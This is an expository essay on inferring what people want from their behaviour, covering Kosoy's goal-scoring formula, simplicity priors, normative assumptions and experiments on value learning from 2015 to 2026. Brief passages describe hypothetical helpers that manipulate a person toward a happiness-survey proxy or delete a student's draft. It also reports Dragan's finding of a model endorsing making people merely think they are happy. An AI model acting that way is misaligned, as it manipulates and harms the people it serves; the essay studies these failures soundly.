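To infer what someone wants, Kosoy first takes the person's beliefs as known, then looks for the utility functions with the highest or nearly the highest score. She doesn't expect this to give a stable answer for everything, and writes that "there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock." The answer should become more stable as agency increases.

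This makes it hard to help someone, because a goal is presumably clearest in a person who pursues it perfectly, and such a person cannot be helped to pursue it better. If the person pursues it imperfectly, errors in the inferred goal could cancel the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully. Kosoy therefore wants to give the helper some advantage over the person, such as extra ways of observing and acting or, as she prefers, faster computers.

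### The uniqueness conjecture

Even perfection does not determine the goal. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two computable utility functions, U₁ and U₂, then those functions are *locally equivalent*. This means that around any possible course of events there are numbers α > 0 and β for which

U₁ = αU₂ + β

holds for every course of events that starts in the same way for long enough. The two functions would then differ only in scale and starting point, at least locally.

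She later marked the conjecture as false as stated. In the counterexample, an agent that is ideal for U₁ never enters a casino, and U₂ agrees with U₁ except that it assigns 0 to every course of events in which the agent goes in. Making an option worse cannot make an ideal agent choose it, so the same policy is ideal for both. The functions still differ, because U₁ can assign different values to a good night in the casino and a bad one, while U₂ assigns 0 to both.

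Kosoy considered several repairs. One compares the two functions only on courses of events that the policy can lead to. That removes the casino, but a helper may need to know the value of things the person never does. Another requires the policy to be ideal even after a wrong move, but it is unclear how to extend this to people, who are not ideal.

A third repair lets utility depend only on what the agent observes, and not on its actions. A reader found a counterexample to this as well. Let k be the number of good days before the first bad one, and compare

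U₁ = 1 − 2^(−k) and U₂ = 1 − 3^(−k)

If one action always makes a good day more likely, taking it every day is ideal for both functions. After one good day, the functions fall short of 1 by 1/2 and 1/3, after two by 1/4 and 1/9, and after three by 1/8 and 1/27. The ratio between the shortfalls keeps growing, so no single α works. This policy is very simple, so it has low agency, and a version of the conjecture restricted to policies with infinite agency might still hold. The reader suspected that this version would also fail but had no example. In a note on the conjecture, Kosoy says that other versions might be true.

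### Drawing policies by tossing coins

The weighting formula also depends on what counts as a random policy. The most obvious choice is to toss a coin in every situation, and the goal of doing exactly what she does then scores highest.

Suppose the woman's policy covers 5,000 situations with two options each. A policy chosen by coin tosses has a 1 in 2^5,000 chance of matching hers, so the copying goal gets 5,000 bits for success. Subtracting the 1,020 bits needed to describe the goal leaves a score of 3,980. Now suppose that her actual goal takes 200 bits to describe, that every situation matters equally, and that she chooses wrongly in 250 of them. About 2^1,427 policies do at least as well as hers, so her actual goal gets 5,000 − 1,427 = 3,573 bits for success and scores 3,373, which is 607 bits less than the copying goal.

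This isn't an accident of the numbers. An observer who knows her environment could rank all policies by how well they serve U and identify hers by its place in the ranking. If N policies do at least as well as hers, her place is at most N, and so

K(π) ≤ K(U) + log₂ N + a small overhead

With n situations, the copying goal scores about n − K(π), and U scores n − log₂ N − K(U). By the inequality, U's score can exceed the copying goal's by at most the overhead. The copying goal scores much higher whenever her policy has a shorter description than a goal plus a list of slips. This happens when her mistakes follow a pattern, as the mistakes that matter most to a helper usually do.

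### Why every score stays below a constant

Drawing policies by simplicity, as Kosoy does, removes this advantage, but it also limits how well any other goal can score. To derive this limit, we assume that the person's life is finite and that a computer can work out how well any policy would serve any goal. A program can then go through every possible policy, work out how well each one serves U, and follow the best.

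The program consists of U and a search routine, so its length is K(U) + c, where c doesn't depend on U. (It includes whatever the routine needs to know about the environment.) It serves U at least as well as anyone could, the woman included. Since a program of this length comes up with a probability of at least 2^(−K(U) − c), she can get at most K(U) + c bits for success, however well she does. Therefore

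score(U) ≤ K(U) + c − K(U) = c

The same argument limits g, which compares lengths directly. With c = 50, a goal of 200 bits can get at most 250 bits for success, although the policy that serves it takes 1,000 bits to describe. The copying goal scores at least about −20, so no goal can score more than about 70 bits higher.

Seventy bits would still be odds of about 10^21 to 1, but a goal reaches the cap only if no method much shorter than exhaustive search serves it as well as the person does. The woman is far from perfect, so some rule of thumb may serve her goal as well as she does. If that rule takes 150 bits, her actual goal scores at most −50, and the copying goal scores at least 30 bits higher. A different reference language could reverse the ranking again. Although g changes by at most a constant from one language to another, this may not keep the ranking stable, because the differences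 between goals are also limited by a constant and the two constants may be about the same size.

This argument does not strictly apply to Kosoy's own definition, which gives the person beliefs based on Solomonoff's prior. No computer can calculate that prior exactly, so no program is certain to find the best policy, which is how AIXI can have infinite agency. For people, this probably makes no difference. A program can approximate the ideal agent by running for a fixed number of steps, and a few extra bits can specify a number of steps too large to write out in the observable universe. Anyone who falls noticeably short of the ideal is likely to do no better than some such program. This last step is a heuristic, not a proof, but Kosoy has accepted the point and regards the version without time limits as a toy model.

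### Making exhaustive search expensive

A time limit on programs could change a goal's score, as AlphaGo's network illustrates. The network's long list of numbers enables it to play Go at a high level without looking ahead. Without a time limit, the list is no evidence that the network "wants" to win, because a short program that searches every possible game would play at least as well. If programs must choose each move within a second, exhaustive search is impossible. The shortest program that plays as well as the network may then be very long, so "it wants to win at Go" can get a very high score.

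Levin's measure Kt, which adds one bit for each doubling of running time, penalises slow programs too little for this. Go has roughly 10^170 possible board positions, so a program that took one step for each would have about 565 bits added for its running time. That raises the cap by hundreds of bits, but a large network can take many millions of bits to describe, so most of that length would still not count. A strict time limit rules out the search altogether but adds another arbitrary setting.

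Suppose the shortest program that serves the woman's goal as well as she does, and decides as quickly, takes 600 bits. Her goal then scores about 600 − 200 = 400. The copying goal stays near zero, because checking whether someone follows her policy takes about as long as running it. This improves on description length alone, under which no argument ruled out the degenerate pairs. But the improvement depends on the 600-bit figure, which is invented. If a quick rule of 150 bits served her goal equally well, a time limit would change nothing.

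*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a planned change of this kind, in which both the prior and the measure of complexity take into account the computation required. Other researchers have avoided the problem by restricting the list of goals. MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and Everitt (2024) adapted a method from inverse reinforcement learning to measure how far behaviour is directed at a known utility function, or at any in a chosen class, and demonstrated it in small experiments. A researcher can leave the copying goal out of the class, but the measurement itself does not exclude it.

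### When a simpler goal scores higher

Even if time limits work and the copying goal loses, the winning goal may be something the person doesn't want. In the bakery example, if health matters most to the woman, buying cake every evening is the worst she can do there. Every policy serves her health at least as well, so her real goal gets no bits for success on those evenings alone. The formula can identify that goal only if she serves it well enough in the rest of her life.

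If she makes 20 equally important choices a week and chooses the healthier option in all but the five at the bakery, "she wants health" gets 5.6 bits for success, because someone tossing coins would make at least 15 healthy choices about 2% of the time. "She wants health, except for cake" fits all 20 choices and gets 20 bits. If the exception takes 10 bits to describe, this second goal still scores about 4 bits higher overall. If the observer treats a year of such choices as separate situations, the difference grows to more than 800 bits. Drawing policies by simplicity instead of by coin toss reduces this advantage, because the exception then adds about as much to the goal's description as it can add to the success. At best, the two goals then score about the same, and a helper still can't tell whether the cake is a mistake.

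A short proxy can also outscore a long goal that the person serves much better. Suppose the woman's considered values take 200 bits to describe and get 230 for success, as before, while "high scores on a happiness survey" takes 60 bits and gets 100. Subtracting length from success gives the survey goal 40 and her values 30. A helper that accepted this result might serve the survey goal best by persuading her to choose the highest rating.

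In general, a considered value U beats a proxy only if

success(U) − success(proxy) > K(U) − K(proxy)

The formula relies on an assumption about competence. It identifies what people want only if each extra bit in the description of their real values goes with at least a halving of the chance that a random policy would do as well as they do. People may not meet this standard. They get quick feedback about pleasure and very little about whether they are living up to a complicated ideal, so they may well pursue pleasure, the simpler goal, more competently.

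Kosoy suspects that a more developed theory would include some of a person's inner life in the policy, along with outward behaviour. The woman's private resolutions to walk past the bakery would then be evidence too, but they would support health as her goal only if making them served her health better than chance.

Kosoy also responds to the broader objection that people are too irrational to have utility functions. She argues that asking whether an AI is "aligned" or "safe" already presupposes that people have fairly well-defined values. She compares such values to the sun's centre of mass, which is useful in astronomy even though it has no exact definition, because nobody can say precisely which particles belong to the sun. This is a reasonable defence of treating people as having goals, but it doesn't support the rate at which the formula trades success against simplicity, and that rate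 decides the outcome in the survey example.

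## 2015 to 2026: what has been added to simplicity, and how well it works

Kosoy's formula can tell a goal from its reverse only because it assumes that people serve their goals better than chance. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a *normative assumption*. It concerns which wants are likely or what counts as a mistake, and no amount of observed behaviour can supply it. They point out that people constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree. Behaviour and simplicity alone could not produce this agreement, so people must share some normative assumptions. Since 2015, researchers have tried to give computers similar assumptions, using lists of known errors, examples of behaviour where the wants are known, access to a person's inner workings, and language models.

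### Where the assumption enters

To apply Bayes' rule, an observer needs the probability of a policy π for someone with the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann write it as

P(π | R) = Σ P(p) × P(π | R, p), summed over all planners p

The last factor is 1 if the planner p turns R into π, and 0 otherwise. The likelihood of R is therefore the total prior weight of the planners that turn R into what the person does, so it is undefined until someone specifies P(p).

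Suppose the woman outside the bakery either wants cake or cares more about her health, and that people who care more about their health are four times as common. If she wants cake, she will buy it under any planner the observer considers. If she cares more about her health, she will buy it only if she is weak-willed. An observer who thinks that 30% of people are weak-willed gives odds of 1.2 to 1 that she cares more about her health. An observer who thinks that 1% are gives odds of 25 to 1 that she wants cake. Watching her on more evenings doesn't make the two observers agree, because weakness of will is a lasting trait that would account for all her purchases at once.

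A simplicity prior supplies values for P(p), but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem on sign-flipped pairs implies that R and −R still have nearly the same likelihood.

### A list of known errors

Evans and colleagues supplied P(p) by listing the planners they would allow. A person in their model has a set of wants, some possibly false beliefs, a degree of impatience k, and a level of random noise. The person either doesn't discount the future or discounts it in one of two ways. A *naive* planner expects its preferences to stay the same, while a *sophisticated* planner foresees how they will change. For example, a naive planner leaves work intending to walk past the bakery but then goes in, whereas a sophisticated planner takes another street to avoid the temptation.

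They gave equal prior probability to all values within fixed limits, so description length played no part. The method still penalises explanations that work only for a narrow range of values. With k = 1 and cake worth 6, the woman plans to walk past when she is ten steps away, then gives in at the counter, only if the health benefit is worth between about 6.5 and 12. If the observer considers every value from 0 to 20 equally likely, only 27% of the prior probability falls in that range, a penalty of nearly 2 bits for this explanation.

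The same effect appeared in an experiment in which 31 people explained one simulated person's route to lunch and 40 explained another's, without being told what the simulated person knew or liked. The researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other". Both the model and the participants favoured false beliefs and preferences over temptation, because temptation required such particular values. With only four categories, this was not a demanding test.

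Another 50 people judged the person who had chosen the donut shop twice and the vegetarian cafe once. Of these, 54% thought that this person preferred the cafe, close to the model's 59%. The 54% had a margin of error of 7 points, so the participants may have been evenly split. A simulated person has no wants beyond those in the program, so the experiments could test only whether the model's inferences matched people's. Evans and colleagues themselves called for a different standard.

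The normative assumption here is the whole list, including the decision to count impatience as an error. Once the list is fixed, simplicity matters little, since the remaining explanations differ by only a few bits. The greater danger is that the person makes an error that isn't on the list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline, having underestimated how long the work takes. An observer whose list contains only impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and a helper might then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

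### Learning the planner from examples

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the errors from data instead of listing them. Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a policy. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar environments. This does not exclude someone who always does the worst thing, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to rational. To use the second assumption, they first trained the network to imitate a rational planner and then let it adjust.

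The researchers tested these methods on 12 simulated people moving around a 14-by-14 grid with rewards or penalties on seven squares. One person was rational, two were impatient, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident and one was underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these. The score is the reward a helper gets by pursuing what the method inferred the person wanted, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The last column gives the share of the rational person's moves that each method predicted correctly after the researchers moved the walls.

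| Method | Average score | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a rational planner | 67% | 61% |
| Assume a noisy planner | 80% | 60% |
| Learn the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards | 90% | 62% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from a rational planner | 86% | 64% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting from nothing | 3% | 72% |

The last row is the clearest experimental example of what Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows. The method with no normative assumption made the best predictions, but its account of what people wanted was almost worthless. It scored exactly 2.6% for each of the 12 people, as expected if its "rewards" were unrelated to what any of them wanted.

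Shah and colleagues were disappointed with the learned planners, because the network plans only approximately. When they replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed a rational planner, the score for the rational person rose from about 87% to 98%. They concluded that approximate planning loses more accuracy than learning the errors gains. This is fair for the people without noise, but the exact method averaged only 72% over all 12 people and scored 9% for two of the noisy ones.

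Known rewards also help a simplicity prior distinguish between planners. The observer sees the planner applied to thousands of reward functions, whereas the difficulty in the argument over Kokotajlo's hypothesis was that the observer never sees it applied to a second one. A planner that ignores the rewards has to store a separate policy for each task, so it is much longer than one that computes the policies from the rewards. A planner that reverses every reward gets the known tasks wrong unless it makes an exception for them. If the exception takes 15 bits to describe, the prior counts against that planner by about 33,000 to 1.

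However, the simplest planner that fits the known tasks may be wrong for others. Shah and colleagues concede that people probably have different biases in different tasks. Suppose the observer knows what the woman wants from her savings, and sees her turn down 9 now for 10 one step later. Her k for money must be below 1/9. If the observer makes the simplest assumption, that she is equally patient about cake, it will never infer that walking past is worth 10 to her, which is the true value, because someone that patient would buy cake worth 6 only if walking past were worth less than 6.67.

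### Behaviour labelled with known wants

An observer with enough labelled examples can do without a planner. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to go straight from behaviour to rewards. It receives several recordings of what someone did, together with a state s, and predicts how much that person wants to be in s. Training minimises the average of

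(predicted reward at s − actual reward at s)²

The prediction that minimises this is the average reward at s among everyone who behaves the same way. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the labelled data grow, the predictions converge on this average, and a helper guided by them does as well on average as the behaviour allows. They assume that the network is flexible enough, training finds the best settings, the labelled states cover every state, and new people behave like those in the training data.

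Suppose the data include 100 people who buy cake every evening and say they wish they did not. Cake is worth 6 to each of them. Walking past is worth 10 for 70 of them and nothing for the other 30, who complain only out of politeness. The average value of walking past is 7, so the helper stops buying cake for anyone. The 30 cake lovers each lose 6 an evening, which averages 1.8 per person across the group, compared with 2.8 if the helper bought cake for everyone. The guarantee therefore applies to the group, and a helper that meets it perfectly can still be wrong about the woman.

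The experiments used a simulated robot arm. In the harder task, the arm had to pick up an object and put it in the right place, but the recordings showed only a gesture towards that place. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the goal, a robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82. One trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, and robots that imitated the gestures scored 0 or less. In another test, the recorded arm reached for the mirror image of its goal, much like a planner that reverses every reward. The labels made it easy to infer the real goal. On Shah and colleagues' grids, the method did at least as well as their learned planner for all 12 simulated people.

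It takes many labels, though. When the recorded arm circled the wrong spot, the harder task needed 1,280 training goals with 10,000 labelled states each, or 12.8 million labels, to reach a score of 0.78. With 80 goals and 100 labels each, the score was 0.02. Where labels were missing, the robot sometimes settled in states that the network wrongly rated highly.

The simulator supplied all these labels, and programs produced all the behaviour, but nobody has a simulator that lists what the woman wants. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that future labels might come from people's ratings, comparisons or facial expressions. These are behaviour too, so someone has to assume how they relate to wants. The method's normative assumption consists of that assumed relation and the assumption that the next person resembles the labelled ones.

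A simplicity prior can help here as in any other prediction problem, and researchers can test it by holding back some of the labels. But it cannot correct systematic errors in the labels. For example, if the labels are questionnaire answers, the simplest rule that fits them predicts what people say in questionnaires.

### A person who is still learning

The learner that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study has a total regret of at most f(T) after T choices, where f(T)/T shrinks towards zero.

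The observer can then find the best option with almost no effort by assuming at each step that the person's previous choice is the best one. Someone who acts on this assumption makes the same choices one step late, so their total regret is at most f(T) + 1. If there are several states, the observer remembers the last choice in each, and the bound becomes f(T) plus the number of states.

The rewards themselves cannot be inferred from behaviour. Suppose a new customer prefers apple cake, worth 1, and buys it from the first day. Lemon cake might be worth 0 or 0.9, but the purchases are the same and the regret is zero either way. Any estimate of lemon cake's value from those purchases is therefore wrong by at least 0.45 in one of the two cases. This error recurs every day, so the total error grows in proportion to time.

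If the learner's choices settle into the Boltzmann-rational pattern, each option's probability is proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how decisive the learner is. An observer can then infer differences in value from how often the learner chooses each option. If the customer buys apple cake three times as often as lemon, the difference in value is ln 3 / β, which is 1.10 if β is 1 and 0.55 if β is 2.

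| What the observer wants to know | Average regret shrinks to zero | Choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| The choice probabilities that the rewards imply | Proved impossible | Conjectured |
| The rewards | Proved impossible | Proved possible |

The conjectures concern errors that grow no faster than the square root of time.

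Both kinds of learner eventually stop making the mistakes that matter most in the bakery. If the woman cares more about her health, she loses 4 every evening and her average regret never shrinks. An observer who assumes that her average regret shrinks must therefore conclude that she wants cake. The rule for finding the best option uses the same reward function as the greedy pair, which puts all the reward on whatever she did last. A helper that followed this rule would copy her, as Christiano feared.

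A simplicity prior adds nothing to that rule. The prior could assign a value to the lemon cake, but the customer's purchases of apple cake would never show whether that value was right.

### Looking inside

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to ask whether examining a person's inner workings could answer questions about their values that behaviour leaves open. Alice holds two kings, and the cards on the table give her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice could fold, but she calls, which means the better hand wins.

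Perhaps she wants money and trusts the odds. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his manner that he has the tens. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann give a program for each:

- Estimate the chance of winning from the cards. If it is above one half, call; otherwise fold.
- Estimate the chance of winning from Bob's behaviour. If it is below one half, call; otherwise fold.

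The programs are about equally long, so a simplicity prior hardly distinguishes them, but anyone who can read them can immediately tell which one describes an Alice who wants money.

Readers of the example pointed out that watching Alice play other hands would also help. In response, *Figuring out what Alice wants* considers an Alice who is not human. If a human Alice sees Bob's cards and folds a winning hand, observers conclude that she wants to lose. They assume that she isn't someone who wants to win but always acts against that goal, and they would have less reason to assume this about an alien.

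Reading the program requires assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann note that it works only if names such as "chance of winning" mean what they appear to mean, and a brain has no such names. An investigator could make some progress without them by changing the cards and checking whether an internal quantity tracks how often Alice would win. That would show which information she uses. But the first program would also fit someone who wants to lose money and always picks the worst option, so even a perfect reading of Alice's beliefs would not show whether she wants to win or lose money.

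A later essay, *Learning human preferences*, distinguishes these kinds of access. With *black-box* knowledge, an observer can predict everything an agent will do. *White-box* knowledge adds the agent's internal parts and how they connect, and *structured* white-box knowledge adds labels that explain what each part does. As with Kokotajlo's hypothesis, one reader objected that there may be no part to label "preferences".

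Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, a companion essay with the same main title, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic view of how many labels would be enough. In the optimistic case, a few labels such as "this case of anchoring is a bias" are enough, because they give a program a rough idea of what a preference is, which lets it learn more from psychology papers and novels. Without those labels, the program could treat every book as just more human behaviour, like a dishonest politician's speech.

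In the pessimistic case, a few examples cannot separate wants from errors because the two are too entangled. Armstrong considers anchoring, for instance, formally very close to a taste and quite unlike other biases such as hindsight bias. A program that learned from a few labelled examples would then go wrong as soon as it met a case unlike them, even if it were more intelligent. People can separate wants from errors because they interpret others partly by projecting their own wants and beliefs. A program that tried to use this ability would first have to find it in the brain, where it may be just as entangled.

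The usefulness of simplicity depends on whether wants form a natural group. If they do, the shortest rule that fits the labels will probably pick them out. Otherwise, it will pick out some other group that happens to include the labelled examples.

A reader of Armstrong's essay suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. If the same wants produce both but the biases differ, any difference between the two comes from bias. The woman buys cake and disapproves of buying it, so the bias would probably be impatience at the counter. This comparison reduces the number of labels needed, but it assumes that what people approve of doesn't simply reflect a different set of mistakes.

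### Short programs in practice

Nobody can search all programs in order of length, but a language model can propose a few plausible ones. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites Solomonoff as the reason to prefer short programs. Its system, ROTE, uses a language model to write concise Python programs that would produce the observed moves, then weighs them by Bayes' rule. Each program gives a probability of 1 − ε to the move it predicts, and the other possible moves share ε equally. With six possible moves and ε = 0.1, one wrong prediction cuts a program's odds by a factor of 45 relative to a rival that predicted the move.

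To test ROTE on people, the researchers asked ten participants to act out ten routines, such as patrolling or collecting blocks, in a small grid world. Another 25 people watched 20 moves and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted the next move about as well as they did. It beat them on some repetitive routines, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but people were much better at anticipating a clockwise patrol or someone gathering all the pink blocks in a corner. The test somewhat favoured ROTE, because the participants followed routines that the researchers had written as programs.

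ROTE makes no normative assumption, and Jha and colleagues say that it predicts only actions. In these experiments, its short programs, which mentioned no wants, predicted behaviour better than *AutoToM* (2025), a system that explains behaviour by beliefs and goals. This result does not support Kokotajlo's hypothesis that the shortest account of a person's behaviour contains the person's wants, though the routines tested were far simpler than a person's life.

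Other systems write the goal, rather than the behaviour, as a program. *GRACE* (2025) uses language models to infer the code of a reward function from demonstrations alone, and recovers accurate rewards from relatively few of them. The demonstrators are experts, so the system's normative assumption is that their behaviour is a good guide to what they want. Given that assumption, simplicity rules out goals with needless exceptions, as it did in the case of a rational person.

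Research on people supports using programs to represent goals. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes a 2016 study by Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, who wrote goals as programs built from smaller goals and found that this captured much of how people infer one another's goals. For *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024), researchers collected single-player games that people had invented, turned each into a program that keeps score, and built a model that generated new games. Human judges could not tell the new games from the originals when both came from the same regions of program space. A model like this could serve as a prior over human goals. But people had stated these goals outright, so the researchers did not have to separate what people wanted from their mistakes.

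*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) represents a mistake as a short change to a correct program. It starts with a program that solves a visual puzzle and looks for small edits that would produce someone's wrong answer, such as replacing one value with another. This works because the puzzle has a right answer. For the woman, suppose the correct program compares 6 for cake with 10 for walking past. One edit divides the later benefit by 2, and another replaces the 10 with a 5. Both make her buy the cake, but the first describes a mistake, while the second changes what she wants.

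The most far-reaching substitute for a simplicity prior is a language model's estimate of what is plausible. *AutoToM* uses a language model to suggest what a person might believe or want, and to estimate how likely each action would then be. That estimate contains the normative assumption, since it specifies how wants lead to actions. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) likewise uses a model to suggest preferences and reason about the actions each would lead to, then compares the model's conclusions with an exact Bayesian calculation.

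Any such set of probabilities can be converted into description lengths, because an explanation with probability P can be given a code of about −log₂ P bits. If a language model gives "she is weak-willed about cake" a probability of 1 in 8 and "she hates cake and always does the worst thing" 1 in a billion, their lengths are 3 and about 30 bits. Choosing the shorter one now gives a sensible answer, but only because the reference language contains a normative assumption, which comes from people writing often about temptation and hardly ever about someone who always does the worst thing.

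Language models' judgements about what people want are not always reliable. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalls worrying in the 2010s that a robot told to clean a room would destroy a house of cards because it had no information that people valued it. By 2024, the language model Gemini could recognise that people would value it. But a model asked whether to make people merely think they were happy, if real happiness were too costly to provide, answered no when it had to explain its answer and yes otherwise. Dragan adds that developers usually train systems on human feedback rather than on a model's predictions of what people want, so a system may pursue the wrong goal even when it can predict the right one.

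*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studies whether researchers can get people to express their preferences in the way a learning algorithm assumes, instead of improving the algorithm's model of people. If they can, the assumption about the planner becomes true of the answers people give. The woman could then reliably tell a helper how much she values cake and health, but her purchases would be as ambiguous as before.
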